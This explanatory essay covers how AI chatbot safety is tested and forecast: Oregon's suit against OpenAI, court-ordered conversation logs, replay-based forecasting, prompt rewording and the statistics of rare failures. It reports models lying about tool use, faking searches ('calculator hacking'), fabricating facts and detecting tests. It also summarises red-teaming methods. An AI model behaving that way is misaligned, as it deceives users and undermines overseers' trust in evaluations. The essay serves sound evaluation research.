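Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November 2026, and its case relies partly on fictional teenage users. Attorney General Dan Rayfield said no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the lawsuit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). He instead cited incidents across the country. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) refers to "multiple studies" that found ChatGPT exposing children to harmful messages.

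Megaw (2026) reports in *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work* that the state's complaint cites Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens, which found that adult accounts did not reliably switch to teenage protections. She also notes that the test results "do not describe all ChatGPT conversations".

That limitation matters less for Oregon's case than it would for a claim about how often ChatGPT harms children. The state is suing under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law, and accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children. If a company advertises that parents will receive alerts, a tester can check this with a few dozen accounts. If alerts failed on correctly linked accounts, that would be evidence that the advertising was misleading, even if few real teenagers had yet needed an alert.

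The evidence also has to match the accusation. According to OPB, the complaint alleges that the teenage version did not alert parents when a young user asked about subjects such as suicide. Common Sense Media's testers received two alerts after the launch, so it is safer to conclude that alerts were unreliable than that there were none, though OpenAI disputes the timing of the tests.

Oregon seeks at least $2.035 billion in damages, plus civil penalties for each wilful violation. Evidence from simulated users can do little to justify those damages. The state would need evidence about real people in Oregon, where hundreds of thousands use ChatGPT, according to its complaint.

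OpenAI did not immediately comment on the suit to OPB. Megaw reports that a spokesman later said the company would keep consulting experts and strengthening its protections.

Eight other states had sued OpenAI a month earlier. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that those states shared lawyers and that their complaints contained long identical passages. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor guide to the amount of independent evidence.

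### When a court orders the logs

Two copyright cases show what a court can do when a company objects that a plaintiff's prompts were unrepresentative. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and attached 100 examples of a model reproducing its articles nearly word for word. Two months later, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. OpenAI said the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, had needed tens of thousands of attempts, and had used deceptive prompts that contained parts of the articles and broke the terms of use. The company wrote that "normal people" do not use its products this way.

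Developers raise the same objections to safety tests. The Times replied that it had only been looking for evidence of copying. Its 100 examples could not settle how ordinary people used ChatGPT, but OpenAI had records of billions of real conversations.

The news organisations in the case at first wanted a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, drawn at random from the two years to November 2024, and the news organisations eventually accepted. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that appeared relevant. It argued that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the alleged copying.

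On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample of ChatGPT conversations, after removing information that could identify users. She refused to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. The judges reasoned that even conversations without copied news could be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depended partly on what people did with ChatGPT. On privacy, Judge Wang noted that the sample was less than 0.05% of the logs OpenAI kept, and that a court order restricted who could see it.

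Calculating a rate also requires the irrelevant conversations. If OpenAI's 99.99% figure was right, about 2,000 conversations in the sample concerned the alleged copying. A search that returned only those 2,000 would show what the copying looked like, but not how rare it was among the 20 million. And if the company chose the search terms, nobody else could check how many cases the search had missed.

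In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers accused Anthropic of copying song lyrics, and the two sides disputed how many of Claude's prompts and answers the company should hand over. This was hard to settle because requests for lyrics might be very rare. If one conversation in 100,000 contained copied lyrics, a sample of one million would include about ten, and a sample of five million would include about 50. Either sample would probably show that copying happened, but the larger one would give a much more precise estimate of how often.

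A data scientist at Anthropic submitted a statement on the sample size, citing an article about margins of error for rare events. Claude had formatted the citation and given the wrong title and authors. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the paragraph containing the citation, said the mistake had damaged the statement's credibility, and ordered a sample of five million records.

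Both orders concerned the exchange of evidence before trial, when judges consider whether material is relevant and worth the cost and loss of privacy. Neither decided whether the plaintiffs' prompts were fair. But both judges dealt with a dispute about ordinary use by requiring the company to share records of it. A nonprofit that publishes a failed test has no power to demand those records.

A sample for a child safety case would need a different design, because an answer that is harmful to a 13-year-old may be acceptable for an adult, whereas lyrics and news articles are recognisable without knowing who asked for them. If OpenAI removed every detail about its users, nobody could calculate a failure rate for teenagers. The court could ask for an age band with each conversation, but this would miss some children because it would rely on OpenAI's imperfect age prediction.

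## How well do test prompts predict what happens with real users?

In the copyright cases, the plaintiffs needed a court order to see how people ordinarily used a chatbot. The developer already has those records and can use them before a release to forecast how often a new model will fail. Most safety tests instead use prompts that someone wrote for the test or chose because they were difficult.

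### How far benchmarks are from ordinary use

AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts) are widely used sets of harmful requests. Kaur compared them with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, using software to score how similar the texts were, once by wording and once by meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks were more similar to each other (about 0.18) than to real messages (about 0.06). The two methods gave closely matching results.

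Part of this gap exists because real use is so varied. People ask chatbots about recipes, tax and broken code, so two random real messages would probably also score low. Even 500 questions about gardening would resemble each other more than they resembled ordinary messages. On two other measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from real messages, which is hard to reconcile with Kaur's view that they partly duplicate each other.

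Kaur also argues, without relying on measurements, that a chatbot can pass a test of any length and still fail a large share of its users. This could happen if the chatbot fails only when someone mentions a particular medicine and no test prompt mentions it. Evaluators can therefore use a clean result to predict how a chatbot will perform with real users only if they have separate evidence that the test inputs resemble the real ones.

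The comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a sample of ordinary use, while benchmark designers were trying to imitate people who want help with something harmful. Their prompts could be far from everyday conversation and still very close to what attackers type. Measuring how close they are to real attacks would take a large public collection of such attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur thinks building one should come before expanding the existing benchmarks.

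A developer who knew exactly how much test prompts differ from real users' prompts still couldn't predict how often a new model will fail, because two prompts that look nothing alike can trigger the same fault. A more direct check is to forecast failure rates from a test, release the model and compare the forecasts with the failure rates in real use.

### Hard prompts from real conversations

The hard prompts in OpenAI's system cards, called "Production Benchmarks", come from real conversations. OpenAI introduced them because recent models were scoring almost perfectly on the older test. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, it described the conversations as "representative of production data". In later cards, it describes them as representative of *challenging examples* from that data, which is more accurate.

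OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows a wider gap between hard prompts and ordinary ones than the 74-fold gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 broke the harassment rules on 17.8% of the hard prompts. OpenAI estimated a rate of 0.056% of turns, about 320 times lower, on a broadly representative sample of recent conversations. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower than that because the estimate left out ChatGPT's other safeguards.

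A set of old failures can also mislead when a developer uses it to compare models. It contains the situations that earlier models got wrong, so it may miss a new model's new faults. The selection can favour the newer model too. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says it expected two older models to do worse than Astra on a fixed set of attacks, because the attacks had been designed to beat earlier models.

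Hard prompts are still useful for checking whether a developer has fixed a known problem. It is less clear that they can predict whether a problem will become more or less common after a release. OpenAI has tested them against another way of making that prediction.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI now uses alongside its hard prompts:

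1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour, and have another model grade every reply. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
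5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

Suppose a student sent the old model six messages, and the method picks the fourth. The new model sees the first four messages and the old model's three replies, then writes a fourth reply. Only that reply counts toward the estimate. The new model is continuing a conversation that the old model shaped, and the method doesn't show what the student would have written next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

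The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of failure, including sexual content and lying about tools.

Most of the forecasts were retrospective. The team registered its forecasts before seeing the outcomes only for GPT-5.4, and not all of those came before the model's release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

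### How good the forecasts were

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the hard prompts' six misses had the same cause. All four models scored perfectly on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. In the ten cases where the hard prompts predicted a change, they were right seven times and the simulation was right nine times. In another 14 cases, the rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, and neither method did much better than chance. The simulation was right in eight of them and the hard prompts in nine.

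The simulation also forecasts actual rates. Its median error was 1.5-fold, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much worse:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
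|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it failed to predict that replies encouraging emotional reliance, one of the faults that testers of teenage accounts complain about, would increase about 2.5-fold.

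A forecast that takes much less work is to assume that every failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not significantly more accurate than this forecast. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Williams and colleagues point out that it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in only three of the other nine.

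Before a release, a developer has only forecasts of which categories will change. Eight of the forecasts implied a change of at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's measured rates, and three of those eight (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) got the direction of the change wrong. In its later system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which should cancel out errors that affect both.

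"Calculator hacking" is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on this behaviour, which it underestimated 21-fold. It predicted a steep fall, but the behaviour became three times as common. Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new problems. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before that model's release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

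The evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better than hard prompts do is also shaky. For the forecasts registered before the release, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 13% of the time if the two methods were equally accurate. That figure fell to 0.6% after the team improved the simulation, then rose to 4.7% after they corrected an error that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. Williams and colleagues say the final result should not count as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

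Results on hard prompts also have to be converted into a predicted failure rate. For each category, the researchers did this by fitting a line through the results of just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt on non-violent crime, which gave a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 11.4. A better conversion might have made the hard prompts more competitive as predictors.

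To find out where the simulation's errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users and the model were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the replay. Differences between the replay and real use explained most of the worst errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what people typed between one model and the next mattered less than the researchers expected. This supports using last month's conversations to predict next month's, at least while the product stays much the same.

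OpenAI has had trouble checking its later forecasts. In April 2026, it estimated that GPT-5.5 would break the harassment rules in 56 of every 100,000 turns. In July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no significant difference between the two models in that category, so changes in the measurement probably caused most of the drop. OpenAI said it had altered its simulation too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, and promised to make such checks a priority. Replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations now gave a median error of only 1.2-fold, but this doesn't test how well OpenAI can predict the behavior of a model nobody has used yet, which is harder.

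Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a set of files, are harder to replay because a developer can't run an unreleased model on live systems to see whether it deletes something. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses in coding tasks from inside OpenAI. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, and a library of past tool responses.

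### Can the model tell that it is a test?

Developers usually complain that tests make a model look more dangerous than it is. A test can also make a model look safer than it is, if the model detects the test and behaves better than usual. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives people or pursues aims its developer did not intend.

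Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The conventional tests were recognizable by their exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

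The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might be checking its work. They found such thoughts in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests.

Replayed conversations avoid most of this problem because real people wrote them. The conventional tests in this comparison were coding tasks, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. None involved an adult posing as a 13-year-old, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT can recognize that kind of test. A model that can identify test transcripts when asked also may not recognize a test during a conversation, or behave differently if it does.

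### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's logs, but they can replay conversations that people agreed to publish. WildChat is a public set of about a million of these conversations, which researchers collected between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of them, had recent OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's production data.

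The forecasts were off by roughly threefold on average, so a forecast of 10 in 100,000 could easily mean a true rate of 3 or 30. That is surprisingly accurate for forecasts based on conversations two or three years old. In a slightly different analysis, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. They also used WildChat to predict which of two OpenAI models would fail less often in a given way. These predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

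WildChat did much worse at predicting six kinds of failure that mostly arise when a model works as an agent, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so there was little agent work to replay. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the rest, but an average error of only 3.6-fold for a group of eight categories that includes all six. The two figures must come from different calculations, and it is easier to trust that the errors were larger in these categories than to trust how much larger they were.

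An estimate that is off by a factor of three can still settle some disputes. If a campaigner says that a chatbot fails in 5% of ordinary conversations and a WildChat replay gives a rate of 0.05%, a threefold error can't explain the hundredfold difference. But the same replay couldn't show whether a new model is 20% safer than the last.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates long artificial conversations to probe for deception, resistance to oversight and other dangerous behaviour. The two rankings almost matched, with a correlation of 0.97 and the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

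Surprisingly, models rank in the same order on everyday chats from 2023 as on Petri, a stress test for dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal something general about a model's safety that carries over to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case we can learn little from the agreement about the rarer dangers that Petri is meant to find.

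Some of the agreement could also arise because newer models do better on almost every test, which would make any two tests tend to rank models in a similar order. The judge is another weak point because it is an OpenAI model and may favour replies that follow OpenAI's rules. Repeating the ranking with o3 as the judge changed little, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same bias.

Even a perfect ranking of the models would not show how often any of them fails. A parent deciding whether a child should use either of two chatbots needs that information, though a buyer choosing between them may need only the ranking.

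### What replayed conversations leave out

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats (which aren't saved to the user's history), conversations with attached files, and any conversations from OpenAI staff, business accounts, the programming interface, or the coding product Codex. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also excluded conversations that combined text with other media such as images.

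These exclusions matter if the people left out write different things, which seems likely in several cases. A teenager who doesn't want a parent to find a conversation about self-harm has a good reason to choose a Temporary Chat, and someone planning a crime has a good reason to opt out of sharing data. A company that builds a talking toy on an OpenAI model would use the programming interface, so children's conversations with the toy would also be missing. OpenAI could show how serious the gaps are by publishing how much traffic each exclusion removes and, where its privacy rules allow, comparing failure rates in the included and excluded traffic.

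Old conversations also leave out people who don't use the product yet. Someone who starts using a chatbot because it can now read medical scans will bring questions that nobody asked it before. Existing users change their behaviour too. After OpenAI told families that ChatGPT could alert parents, some teenagers may have stopped confiding in it, while others may have tested what would trigger an alert. Replaying conversations from before the announcement would not reveal either reaction. For this reason, Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their results when a model gains major new abilities.

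The method cannot measure very rare failures either. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For the invented chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would happen almost 500 times a day. An average over all traffic can also hide a high failure rate in a small vulnerable group.

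OpenAI holds the conversations, decides what counts as a failure and supplies the grading model. Checking the forecast after release does not remove this dependence on OpenAI, because the same model grades both the simulated and the real conversations. If the model misses a kind of harm, it will miss it in both sets, and the forecast will look accurate. For example, none of the 20 categories covers a failure to direct someone in a crisis to help, which was one of the main faults Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens.

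OpenAI could add that category, replay only conversations from teenage accounts and let an outside evaluator check the grading.

### The same request in other words

Evaluators who write their own prompts usually word each request only one way. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the results depend on that wording. They prepared five versions of 370 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent every version to five models that are now fairly old.

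Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. To check whether chance explained this, the researchers sent the original wording to two of the models five times, with randomness set as low as possible. None of the 370 requests went from a safe answer to an unsafe one.

No version was the most dangerous for every model, and most of the statistically significant effects made models safer. Whether the original wording understates the danger depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The middle column here is a plain average of the published rates for the five versions:

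| Model | Unsafe answers, original wording | Average of five versions | Requests unsafe in at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro fails on a larger share of requests in their original wording than it does on average across the versions, but that share is only about half the share that fail in at least one version. The last column matters when a user is willing to keep rephrasing. For people who ask once, the average is closer to what an evaluator needs, but it should give more weight to the most common wordings. The five versions in the study are not a sample of how people write, and three of the four rewordings came from the same Chinese translation software.

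Rewording also changed answers to harmless requests. In a separate set of 250 harmless prompts, 6% to 18% got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in another version. The harmful and harmless sets covered different topics, so the two ranges are not directly comparable. Some rewordings changed the request itself. The judge decided that only 82% of the indirect questions kept their original intent, so some of the apparent improvement in safety came from asking for something milder.

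These results limit what either side can prove by retyping a disputed prompt. A developer who changes a few words and gets a safe answer has shown that the failure depends on the wording, but the tester may still have found a real fault. One bad answer does not show that the chatbot would fail most people who ask for the same thing. Each side could send twenty natural versions of the request, preferably in real users' words if the developer will share them, and report how many got unsafe answers.

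## How much testing shows that a failure is rare?

A developer who says a failure "almost never happens" may only mean that it never happened during testing. Suppose a chatbot gives safe answers to all 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench. It might never fail on prompts like these, or it might fail too rarely for a failure to show up in 520 tries.

### What zero failures can rule out

If each prompt independently has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean result became a 5% fluke:

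(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

When n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 520 prompts with no failures, the exact bound is 0.57%. If those prompts represented real use, the result would still be compatible with about 5,700 failures in a million conversations.

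The true rate may be far below the bound. The chance that the rate is under 0.57% also depends on what was known before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

Kaur calculates how often an unsafe model would get a clean result by luck:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | about 0% | about 0% |
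| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | about 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a better than even chance of passing a 520-prompt test. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

Showing that a model has improved takes more prompts than showing that its failure rate is below a limit. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model.

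In an example from computer security, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small model to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. The original and the retrained model typically both made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts each. The upper bound on the failure rate was therefore 0.15% for both, and the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

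### When a clean result outweighs a failure

How far should a clean result change anyone's mind? Kaur compares two possibilities: the model fails at a worrying rate, p_u, or at an acceptable rate, p_s. After n prompts without a failure, the likelihood ratio is:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

This is the chance of a clean result at the worrying rate divided by the chance of one at the acceptable rate. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is the worrying kind by Λ₀ gives the new odds. A ratio near 1 means the test revealed almost nothing, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. If exactly one prompt causes a failure, the ratio is instead:

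Λ₁ = (p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

Suppose a regulator starts out undecided, giving each possibility a 50% chance, and the acceptable rate is half the worrying one. With 520 prompts, Kaur's formulas give these results:

| Worrying rate | Chance that the model is the worrying kind, after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 21% | 35% |
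| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |

In the first row, even one failure is reassuring, because a model of the worrying kind should have failed about five times. In the last row, neither kind of model is likely to fail in 520 prompts, so a clean result hardly changes the odds, while a failure nearly doubles them. A clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the worrying rate is above about 1 in 750, and weaker when it is below. Doubling the number of prompts halves that threshold.

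Kaur turns this into two theorems about a test with a practical limit of N prompts. If a regulator wants a clean result to multiply the odds by τ or less, and r is the acceptable rate divided by the worrying rate, the boundary is roughly:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)]

A large enough fixed set of prompts within the limit can supply the evidence only if the failure rate is above this level, however varied the prompts are. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a test cannot even halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

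The choice of τ depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts undecided, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should want the odds that the model is unsafe to fall 100-fold. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if the worrying rate is 1 in 100, but 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Both figures use Kaur's acceptable rate, which is half the worrying rate. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the worrying rate, 509 prompts would be enough instead of 915.

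The scoring rule can also change whether a model's failures count as rare. A tester who includes partial or borderline failures has more to find, but the result then describes a broader kind of failure.

A single failure can also show that a model is able to produce a certain output. Once a tester has reproduced working instructions for a nerve agent from a model, no number of clean results can show that the model can't give them.

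### What counts as one trial

These formulas assume independent trials. Fifty rewordings of a request for a phishing email are not fifty independent trials, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse most of the others. Statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. If results within each cluster are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as a single observation, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

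If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in clusters of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within clusters, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%, though Kaur warns that using the smaller number in the formula gives only an approximation. The correlation can be much higher. It was 0.258 in *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots name in their answers, so its 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt, provided only as much information as 407 independent answers.

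Kaur found an ambiguous count in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts produced at least one answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The failure rate per prompt was 1.2%. The rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience, could have been anywhere from 0.24% (one bad answer for each of the four prompts) to 1.2% (five for each).

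Repeating a prompt can still reveal failures that a single answer would miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small models on 313 harmful requests, sent without any tricks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request with normal randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Those samples total more than three million answers but cover only 313 requests.

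In red teaming, too, an expert who sends a chatbot 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial. According to Kaur, a second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying over nothing from the first attempt.

One such campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In an example with invented figures, Kaur supposes that a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. If the campaign doesn't break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Getting the same evidence from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if the worrying failure rate were 1 in 1,000.

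But if a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, even five unsuccessful campaigns would provide slightly less evidence than that single campaign. So a red team's failure to break a model can be weak evidence that the model is safe, even if the team's attacks usually succeed. To learn how strong the evidence is, the team also needs to try its methods on a model known to have the weakness and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur says developers routinely build models with a known weakness but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against them.

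### From the tested inputs to real use

Even a large number of independent test prompts can bound the failure rate only for the distribution they came from. To apply that bound to real users, an evaluator needs an assumption that links the distribution of test prompts to that of the prompts users send.

One possible assumption limits how badly the test under-represents any kind of input. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in real use as in the test distribution, then:

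failure rate in real use ≤ k × failure rate in the test

With k = 10, a clean result on 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 5.7% instead of 0.57%. With k = 175, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. If the test distribution leaves out something that users write, no value of k is large enough.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show how much the choice of prompt distribution affects estimates of rare behaviour. They turned random numbers into prompts using the vocabulary of a second model, then estimated how often the tested models gave extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates changed substantially when they used a different model's vocabulary. They therefore treat each probability as a property of the model and the prompts together, not as an estimate of how common the behaviour is in real use.

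The standard remedy is to test each group of users separately and weight each result by the group's share of traffic:

overall failure rate = Σ (group's share × group's failure rate)

This separates what the tests measured from what the evaluator assumed about the traffic. It still depends on the linking assumption, because the prompts for each group have to represent that group.

The invented chatbot with 100 million conversations a day failed in 0.01% of conversations with typical users, 2% with vulnerable users and 40% with hostile users. Suppose vulnerable users stay at 1% of traffic while the hostile share varies, with typical users making up the rest:

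| Hostile share of traffic | Overall failure rate | Failures per day | Share of failures from hostile users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | about 34,000 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% | about 70,000 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.43% | about 430,000 | 93% |

The overall rate rises nearly 13-fold although no test result has changed.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version of this formula that counts only failures caused by attackers. If attackers make up one in 1,000 users and their attacks succeed 5% to 25% of the time, the overall failure rate is between 5 and 25 in 100,000. They do not fix the attackers' share, and they say that the formula only rescales an attack rate and does not model how real users behave.

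A developer who doesn't know what share of traffic comes from hostile users can calculate the largest share that would still meet a target failure rate. The invented chatbot's overall failure rate stays below 0.1% as long as hostile users send less than about 0.18% of the traffic. Critics could then ask the developer for evidence that the actual share is below that limit.

Testing groups separately also gives a more precise estimate from the same number of tests. A random sample of 10,000 of the chatbot's conversations would include only about ten with hostile users and 100 with vulnerable ones. For a failure rate of 0.07%, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) would be 0.026 percentage points. Testing 8,400 conversations with typical users, 1,200 with vulnerable users and 400 with hostile users would cut it to 0.012 points.

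Most of the tests still need to cover typical users, because they send nearly all the traffic. Finding no failures in 3,000 of their conversations would not rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, which is higher than the chatbot's overall rate.

### Forecasting failures that no test has found

Some failures are too rare to show up reliably even in a very large test. A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that researchers could include more of the conversations likely to go wrong in future replays, then adjust the estimate to account for the extra ones.

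Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from prompts that came close to causing a failure. A chatbot's answers vary, so a prompt it refused during a test may still have some chance, p, of getting a harmful answer next time. They estimate p for every test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

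ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts too rare to appear in the test. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 100,000. The line then predicts a chance of about one in 3,000 for the riskiest prompt in 100,000.

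Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. To save computing time, in most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other ways.

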